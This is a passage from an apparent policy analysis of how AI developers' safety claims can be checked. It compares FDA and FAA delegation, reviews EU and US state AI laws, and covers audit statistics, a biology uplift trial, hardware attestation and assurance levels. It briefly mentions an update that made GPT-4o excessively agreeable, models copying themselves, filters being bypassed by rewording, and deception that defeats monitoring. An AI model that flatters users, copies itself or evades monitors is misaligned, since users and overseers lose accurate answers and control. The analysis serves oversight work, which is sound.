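FDA staff met the companies' engineers, security specialists, clinical staff and customer service teams. They examined 12 aspects of each organisation, including its leadership, risk management, testing and control of outside contractors. They also identified 250 measures that such companies could use to monitor themselves, including complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and returning to an earlier version). The FDA found data on whether procedures worked more informative than the written procedures alone.

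The FDA then tested whether an appraisal of the company could replace some of the usual evidence about a product. Reviewers went back to old applications and considered the effect of replacing part of the software documentation with a summary of the appraisal. They concluded that the summary should be either a bare statement that the company had passed, which they would accept without further review, or a report detailed enough to examine in depth. A summary between the two left reviewers with more questions than it answered, especially if they had not seen an appraisal themselves.

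For new applications, the FDA planned to compare its ordinary reviews, which alone would count, with mock reviews based on its appraisals of companies. But it could formally use the new approach only for "De Novo" devices, which are novel products of low or moderate risk, so it had few devices to study. When the FDA classifies such a device, the special rules it sets also apply to equivalent devices from other manufacturers, including those it has never appraised. The device law gave the FDA no good way to trust one company's product more than another company's equivalent.

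In September 2022, the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law. According to RAPS, at least one expert had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority. The FDA also found that an appraisal of the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that finding would hold even if Congress changed the law. It considered those reviews particularly valuable for riskier and novel devices, and it wasn't yet ready to identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough. It did think appraisals could save companies from submitting the same information about their software development with every application.

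The FDA assumed from the start that well-run companies make safer products, so the pilot is weak evidence on that question. The companies also volunteered, and the early appraisals had no preset criteria, which made their results less specific than regulators needed. Still, the FDA had hoped that company appraisals would work, so its insistence on clinical data for particular devices is somewhat informative.

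In December 2022, Congress passed a narrower solution, a law that lets the FDA approve a plan listing the changes a manufacturer expects to make to a device and how it will test them. The manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but needs a new review for significant changes outside the plan.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The FAA relies on manufacturers much more than the FDA does. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, a company's employees can decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet safety rules. The FAA chooses which decisions to delegate. About 1,500 people on Boeing's payroll had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

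Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading set off a program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, about four times as far.

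The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that some FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they had not. An international panel that included the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities had found in 2019 that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS, and wasn't involved enough, to independently assess whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. Different groups had received only fragments of the information about MCAS. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

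A September 2020 report by the House transportation committee's Democratic staff described an early simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected to the specialists' conclusions.

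A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation was less critical of delegation. It concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA needed to keep delegating work. It also doubted that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new design would have made the plane safer.

These findings can be reconciled. The special committee could be right that the FAA lacks the staff to do everything itself and that many delegated decisions are sound. But the other investigations show that the FAA could not tell which decisions needed its attention after Boeing changed MCAS. Boeing's employees were competent to recognise the danger, but that did not ensure they would report it to the FAA against their employer's interests.

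In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened it. It required the FAA to vet the people who act on the agency's behalf, barred companies from interfering with their work, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA had taken back the final approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019, and it let Boeing resume some of those approvals only in September 2025.

### What current AI rules cover

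AI rules combine the two approaches. The table compares the main rules for general-purpose models and their auditors as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What it addresses | Who checks | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models, through duties on the companies that provide them | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines, or an order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
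| EU code of practice | A company's procedures and its models | The AI Office, and usually outside evaluators for the riskiest models | No separate penalty, but the duties in the Act still apply |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers and their most powerful models | A state office and the attorney general | Fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers' safety frameworks, reports and models | Independent auditors from 2028, state officials and the attorney general | Fines |
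| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek an official designation | The state's Government Operations Agency | Suspension or loss of the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or conducts certain AI audits | The same agency | Removal from a registry and referral to the attorney general |
| White House Accord | Companies' controls over their models | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | No legal penalty |

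The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models place duties on the provider but do not approve a model for a particular use. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider must give technical documentation to the authorities on request, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

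The voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks and reports to the AI Office on each model the chapter covers. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, but not if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in another way.

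Other parts of the EU AI Act do rely on intended use. A system counts as "high-risk" if it is meant for certain purposes, such as sorting job applications. Once the rules for these systems apply, a company that adapts a general-purpose system for such a purpose can take on its provider's legal duties. This moves responsibility to whoever chose the new use, somewhat as it moves to doctors when they treat patients off-label, but the company must then meet requirements that a doctor would not face.

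The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the provider to take a model off the market, which matters more than a fine if the model is dangerous.

### Auditing a company against its own framework

American states have written rules mainly for companies. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's law follows the same basic template as California's and New York's. A large developer must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The Illinois framework must cover risks from models that a developer uses internally (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), which an approval system for products on sale would miss.

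Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that developers in Illinois and New York have 72 hours to report an incident, while developers in California have 15 days. Illinois also requires developers to tell a suitable public safety authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois adds annual independent audits for developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) saw this as a shift away from rules that rely on documents written by developers. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies (Wilson Sonsini). The auditor must have access to the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026), and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report.

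The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. If the invented developer's framework requires a virus test before every release, an auditor could find that it skipped one. But if the required test is weak, the auditor might only confirm that the developer ran it. This is why Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that no law requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risks. According to the House report, the 737 MAX had also met the FAA's requirements.

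The promise to stop has a similar weakness. If the developer put it in its framework, breaking it could violate the law. But under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the same template, a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So a company could lawfully withdraw the promise when it became expensive to keep, though the public would at least learn of the change and could question it.

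The fines are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the Illinois limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and New York's limits are the same. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. It would hardly deter a developer that stood to gain $200 million by skipping a test, though the developer might fear bad publicity or lawsuits over any harm. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so a customer who discovers a violation can't sue under it.

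The New York law gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services a role in overseeing developers, but doesn't require an annual independent audit. The main duties in New York and Illinois begin on January 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly officials will read the frameworks or what auditors will find.

### Deciding who may audit

States that rely on auditors need a way to decide which ones are competent. California addressed this in September 2026 with two laws aimed at auditors. The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and are independent of the companies they assess. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing those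 that fail to meet proper standards.

The law does not require developers to hire one of these organisations to develop or release a model in California. An audit using a suitable standard can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but it doesn't settle the case, and the state does not endorse the audited model. Developers therefore have some reason to seek an audit, but they can't treat the result as a general certificate of safety.

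SB 813 requires applicants to tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so the agency could designate one organisation for chemical safeguards and another for computer security. However, the bill doesn't require each designation to have a defined scope, as a testing laboratory's accreditation does. If the agency gave each organisation a broad designation, customers might assume that computer security experts could also judge the claim about the virus.

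Under the second law, AB 1405, the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Registered auditors must follow rules on independence and integrity, and anyone can report their misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Registration shows that an auditor has accepted certain duties, but not that it can detect a dangerous ability in a model.

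### The White House Accord and Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for companies to check themselves. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

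The one-page accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't break into outside systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board then receives the findings and sees that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

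The accord's outside auditors might find serious problems, but they would report to the company's board, and the accord gives no public official the power to act if the board does nothing. In this respect the accord requires more trust than the FAA's delegation did, because the FAA could always take its powers back. The signatories said that legislators or regulators might adopt the measures later. Until then, the accord is a set of claims about the companies' conduct, and outsiders can test parts of them by asking each company to name its auditor and its committee.

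Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that states were still acting without one. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and which would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that the Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", so the Secretary could order the halt that the invented developer has only promised.

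The original bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Trahan proposed on November 19 to let more protective state laws survive, but had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still normally need the president's signature.

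Congress may also have to decide who oversees the auditors. DLA Piper described a separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. This would be closer to laboratory accreditation than California's voluntary designation is, especially if each licence listed the kinds of risk an organisation could assess.

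### When nobody can list the uses in advance

Device approval works because the maker can say what a device is for, but a developer can't list everything customers will do with a general-purpose model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, developers in Illinois must state a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on it. Unlike a device maker, the developer doesn't need approval for those uses, and customers can find others later.

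Regulators can still approve products built on a model. If a company adapts the invented developer's model to read brain scans, the FDA can assess how well it reads them without considering how well it translates letters. This is a good reason to keep using product rules in medicine, but it doesn't help with the virus claim, because nobody will apply for approval to sell advice on growing viruses. Off-label use by doctors is also a poor comparison, because a person who wants to release a virus will not take professional responsibility for the result.

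A developer could use the FDA's plans for approved changes to describe routine updates to its filter and the tests it would run after each one. But it could not list the new abilities that further training might produce, because it would discover them only by testing the model afterwards.

The cases in which regulators relied on firms don't show whether regulators should judge AI developers as a whole. Investigators studied the 737 MAX because it failed, so their reports can't show how often delegation succeeds. The FDA never compared the safety of products from companies that passed an appraisal with that of products from companies that didn't. Aircraft and medical devices also have physical limits and long records of accidents and injuries, which help regulators decide what to look for. There is much less experience with AI models, so a company's own engineers may have an even greater advantage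 over officials than Boeing's had.

The MCAS failure is still a useful warning because the product changed after the regulator had decided how closely to examine it. Developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft, so an annual audit could easily describe a model that customers no longer use. Illinois partly deals with this by requiring a new report before a developer releases a substantially modified model. But the developer writes that report, and the auditor may not examine it until months after the release.

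## How a specific claim by a developer can be checked

An auditor who examines the hypothetical developer's filter months after a release must first find out whether customers still use that filter. This is easy with ordinary software, because a security report lists the affected version and users can look up which version they have. It is much harder with a model accessed over the internet. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that a model's public name refers to a service made up of the model itself, hidden instructions, filters, search tools and other software. The company can change any of these and keep the name.

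In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

OpenAI attaches a "fingerprint" code to replies, which should help customers notice when the system behind a model name changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of these codes for six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the names was stable enough to support a safety claim, not even names with a date meant to fix the version. A new code may reflect only new hardware, so it doesn't show that a model has become less safe. But if outsiders can't tell which system a claim described, they can't tell whether the claim still holds, even if it was true when the company made it.

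### From a statement to a test

Besides naming the system, the developer has to state the conditions under which a claim holds, the number that counts as success, and the evidence that would show the claim was wrong. The table shows the three statements rewritten this way. The figures are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own.

| | Virus claim | Filter claim | Promise to stop |
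|---|---|---|---|
| System | One exact version of the model, with the filter off | The exact model and filter that customers reach | Every new model, including those that only staff use |
| Conditions | Novices work for eight weeks on a harmless virus, some with the model and some with only the internet | Chemists write new requests that the developer has not seen | Testers use a copy of an ordinary network, sealed off from the internet |
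| Threshold | The model makes success at most 1.5 times as likely | At most 1% of requests get a useful answer | The model copies itself and runs for a day in at least 1 of 20 attempts |
| Refuting evidence | A trial clearly shows a larger increase | 16 or more of 1,000 requests get through | Training continues more than 24 hours after a positive test |

The original virus claim was that the model "cannot guide" an untrained person through growing a virus. But some people might manage it with a search engine alone, so the success of someone who also had the model would not show that the model had helped. The new wording therefore compares people who have the model with people who don't. The testers switch off the filter because someone might bypass it, or steal the model and run it without the filter.

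If the filter stops 99% of requests, 16 or more out of 1,000 would get through in only about one test in 20, so that result would count strongly against the claim. Four or fewer failures would be good evidence for it, because a filter that stopped less than 99% would do that well at most 3% of the time. Between 5 and 15 failures would leave the question open, though a developer might present 12 as rough confirmation.

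Even if a model does refuse 99% of dangerous requests, that figure may reassure people more than it should. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one. It would be more useful to know how often a determined person gets help within a week, or how quickly the company closes the accounts of people who keep trying.

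The promise to stop is now harder to evade, because the new wording defines "proves able" as one success in 20 attempts and "stop" as stopping within 24 hours. Outsiders can now repeat the self-copying tests, but they still can't test what the company would do after a positive result.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a laboratory sends the filter 3,000 dangerous requests and it stops them all. A filter that occasionally fails could also have passed this test. If it fails at a rate *p*, the chance that it stops one request is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it stops *n* independent requests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

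(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. This shortcut is called the rule of three.

For 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people then sent the filter ten million requests of the same kind, any number of failures from zero to 10,000 would be consistent with the test. The laboratory would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to ten failures in ten million.

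Drug researchers have the same problem when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as a regulatory requirement in such cases, and notes that researchers can apply it to subgroups. For the filter, this means that if trained chemists wrote only 60 of the 3,000 requests, the bound for requests like theirs is about 5%, however well it handled the rest.

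When researchers report no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for it. If the laboratory uses software to judge the filter's failures, and the software misses half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The trials must also be independent. A laboratory that rewords 30 questions 100 times each has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and 30 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. The bound is also valid only if the test requests resemble those people will send, which is often doubtful for AI models.

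### Which checks suit which claims

Much of the thinking about how to check developers' claims goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020). The report defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence and arguments. Many companies had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders had few ways of telling whether the companies followed them. The report recommended ten remedies, including outside audits, teams that attack a company's own systems, rewards for finding flaws, shared records of incidents, and secure hardware. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, which said in its summary of the report that it would look to adopt several of the remedies. OpenAI didn't say which ones or when, so outsiders could hardly have checked that statement.

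The virus claim calls for a capability test, in which testers try to get as much as they can out of a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The filter needs a safeguard test, in which testers attack the whole service. These testers also need to know which services the company runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a developer may have previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly approve the public product and miss a more dangerous version elsewhere.

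Neither kind of test shows whether the developer published all its results. To check that, auditors have to read internal documents, repeat some of the company's own tests, and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. Suppose the developer ran 20 tests and hid three bad results. An auditor who picked five tests at random from the internal log would have a 60% chance of finding at least one of the three, and one who picked ten would have an almost 90% chance. But this works only if the log is complete. Interviews may help when it isn't, since an engineer may remember a missing test.

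Incident records show what happened in real use. For example, they might show that the filter often fails in Finnish, a language the testers never tried. But a company can record only the failures it notices, and a count of failures means little without the number of runs, as the dispute over OpenAI's 80 reported losses of control showed.

Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power often connect such evidence by setting out claims, arguments and evidence separately, and the 2020 report recommended the same for AI. For the filter, the claim would be that it stops 99% of requests, and the evidence would be the laboratory's results. In the argument, the developer would have to explain why the laboratory's requests resemble real ones and why the version the laboratory tested is the one in service. Critics could then see which step was weakest.

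Most customers will never read an argument like that. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent certifiers to check developers' claims for them. They compare the AI market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't distinguish good products from bad ones and therefore discount all sellers' claims equally. A careful developer then can't charge more for its care. A certificate would help buyers recognise careful developers, provided that certifiers examined what happened to people in real use as well as internal procedures and tests. They also want evidence that a system does enough good to justify its risks.

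This approach would suit a hospital's diagnostic software, because doctors learn every week whether its diagnoses were right. It would suit the virus claim badly, because checking that claim against real outcomes would mean waiting for an outbreak. A certificate for the virus claim would therefore have to rest on tests, and would be no more reliable than those tests. A certificate for doing more good than harm would also be much broader than any of the developer's three claims, and harder to prove wrong.

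### A trial with laboratory novices

The largest public trial of a claim like the one about the virus took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

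Five tasks represented steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but participants worked with a modified virus of a kind not known to cause disease. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers lowered the threshold for producing the virus after the study ended, but before they learned who had been in which group.

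Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Even this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

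Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices less successful or more than twice as successful. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to complete the main tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer did, and at the actual rates the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a difference on the main measure is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

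The participants also seem not to have got the most out of the models. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and novices may not have noticed the errors. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone better at using AI might have done better, although within the AI group, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

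The trial supports only the narrow claim that the leading models of mid-2025, without their safety classifiers, probably gave no more than modest help with these tasks to people with little laboratory experience. Most of these people were undergraduates, and they worked alone with materials supplied. The trial doesn't support the invented developer's original claim that its model "cannot guide" an untrained person, because four people with AI completed the central tasks, though AI may not have been the reason. Half of the participants also came from biological fields, so many had some scientific training. The trial wouldn't confirm the reworded claim either, because the interval extends well beyond an increase of 1.5 times.

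The trial can't show how much AI would help experts, teams, or people who had to find their own materials and equipment. The newest model it tested came out in August 2025, so a developer that cited the result for a model released in late 2026 would be relying on evidence about a different model.

One of the two funders of the trial by Hong and colleagues was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct. But each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, so the industry had a say in whether the results were published. Registering the trial in advance would at least have made it harder to withhold a bad result unnoticed.

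### Proving which model ran

Even a good trial is of little use to a customer who can't tell whether she is using the model it tested. She could check this using a method called remote attestation. Some processors can seal off part of a computer, called a trusted execution environment, so that the operating system can't read what happens there. The processor measures the software that starts inside and signs a report of the measurement with a key built into the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how someone elsewhere can use the report to check that approved software started on genuine hardware.

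*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied this to safety tests. The developer puts its encrypted model into the sealed area and the auditor adds an encrypted test, so neither has to show its secrets to the other. The computer runs the test and signs a record that links the result to the model and the test, identifying each by a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A public log keeps the record. When a customer later sends the model a question, she gets the answer and a signed statement showing that the answer came from the model with that test result.

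The researchers built a prototype with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip running the same model at higher precision, and the prototype was about 100 times slower. They thought graphics chips with built-in security could cut the extra cost to as little as five times the normal price. Cryptographic proofs could do a similar job with less reliance on special hardware, but they are still orders of magnitude slower than running the model normally.

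In one of the prototype's tests, the model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases. The signed record proved that this model got this result on this test, but not that 2.4% was acceptable or that the test covered the right dangers. A developer could get the same kind of record for a perfect score on a useless test.

The record also covers only what someone chose to measure. If it identifies the model but not the filter, the company could weaken the filter without changing the model's hash. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes recording the filters and other settings, and logging every change to them. Auditors would still have to judge whether those settings did what the company said they would.

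Attestation replaces some of the trust in the developer with trust in the company that made the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that attackers may be able to extract secrets from the chip's sealed areas by measuring power use or timing. Researchers disagree about how well these areas resist physical attacks. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to keep out someone with access to the machine, while *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that the sealed areas are not designed to withstand a physical attacker. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that Nvidia did not claim its version was secure against sophisticated tampering. The warning about physical attackers deserves more weight here because the developer whose claim is being checked may own the machines.

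Customers can't yet use attestation to check the leading models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such protection for the models they serve, and Google offers secure machines to cloud customers but no attested replies from Gemini. *From Models to Services* (November 2026) still listed as an open problem how to verify, at full commercial scale, which closed model a company is serving. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. But the trials so far have used only small systems that are not in commercial service.

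### Four levels of assurance

The 2020 report described ways of checking claims but gave no common scale for rating how thorough a check was. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote independent audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. Alongside the launch, Brundage and his new co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

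| Level | What auditors would have | What they could still miss | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks or months with one system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Already possible in January 2026 |
| 2: moderate | Several months, deeper access to systems, samples of logs, and interviews across the company | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
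| 3: high | Several years, full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous monitoring, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice in January 2026 at level 1, where auditors take most of a company's statements at face value. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading ones. In September, developers promised outside evaluators employee-level access, which could take some checks beyond level 1 if the developers provide it and the evaluators complete their audits.

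A level 1 audit could test the filter, or look for obvious signs that the model helps with viruses. Auditors would probably need level 2 to find out whether the developer had published only its best results. They would need level 3 or 4 to rule out a secret training run after the company had promised to stop. Brundage and colleagues estimated very roughly that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Those sums are small for a company that earns $500 million a year. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they may benefit if audits become common.

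They argued that auditors should examine the whole company even when checking a narrow claim. For example, a developer might protect its public service with a good filter but store the model so carelessly that someone steals it and runs it without the filter. Every statement about the filter could be true, and the public would still be in danger. They also thought that auditors can better decide how far to believe an internal document if they know who wrote it and what that person stood to gain. These arguments support people who want to judge the developer as a whole, though the auditors would still collect evidence on particular matters instead of forming a general impression.

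### Why promises are the hardest to check

Five of the six sample claims in the 2020 report are promises. One of them, that a company will "act in a way that aligns with society's interests", is so vague that almost no conduct would clearly break it. The report defines auditing as an assessment of an organisation's "present or past behavior", so an audit can't establish that a company will keep a promise. The report acknowledges that some important claims can't be verified.

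A company's record helps only a little, because companies rarely have to keep promises that are very expensive to keep. Suppose the invented developer has had to keep three such promises and kept them all. Even if those cases were independent and similar to the promise to stop, the calculation used for the filter would give an upper bound of 63% on how often the company breaks such promises. The real rate may be far lower, but three cases are too few to establish that.

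Outsiders can also watch the company rehearse a halt to training. A rehearsal would show that staff know how to stop the training, but not that the directors would let them. The 2020 report suggested looking at incentives, including whether a company has made legally binding commitments. If a contract required the company to pay a large sum for continuing, outsiders would have more reason to expect it to stop.

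If a developer says it has halted training, hardware records could show whether it has. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer produces a verifiable receipt for every job its chips have run. If the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres and none is for training, no training run took place on those chips. If they account for only 92% of capacity, the other 8% could have been used for training. The method also depends on knowing about all the developer's chips, including any it rents elsewhere.

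Even at level 4, Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion was that a company had complied with agreed limits, allowing for possible attempts to cheat. Auditors with that much access might quickly discover that the developer had kept training a model that could copy itself, but they couldn't have certified beforehand that the developer would stop.

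## Whether tests of an opaque model hold outside the tests

Auditors can test what a model does today, though they can't test a promise in advance. The hypothetical developer's claims about the virus and the filter are useful only if the model behaves the same way later, with people and in settings that no laboratory tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of a test.

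Domain-specific trust requires knowing the limits of the domain, and engineers can state these for most machines. They know that a lift that safely carries ten people will also safely carry six, because they understand how the strain on the cable depends on the load. Nobody understands a large language model well enough to tell from the requests it handled safely in tests which similar ones it will also handle safely. The model may treat two requests quite differently even if they look alike to a chemist.

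### Relying on a record without an explanation

Some philosophers think we can be justified in relying on a system that nobody understands. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied this idea, under the name computational reliabilism, to computer simulations too complex for a person to follow. Durán (2025) extended it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency*.

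Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, explain why one might not want to wait for transparency. Researchers often explain an opaque model with a second, simpler program, and then need a reason to believe that program. An explanation may also fail to show that the output is right. If software classifies a mole as melanoma because the mole is asymmetrical and more than 6 mm wide, a doctor who knows this still doesn't know whether the patient has melanoma. Computational reliabilists look instead at how well the system performs technically, what scientific knowledge went into it, and whether its results have survived testing and argument among scientists.

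Durán's main example of why a high score isn't enough is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It sorted about 1,850 identity photographs with roughly 95% accuracy. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it hadn't simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of his face. He also wonders whether the accuracy would last with a larger and more varied set of photographs.

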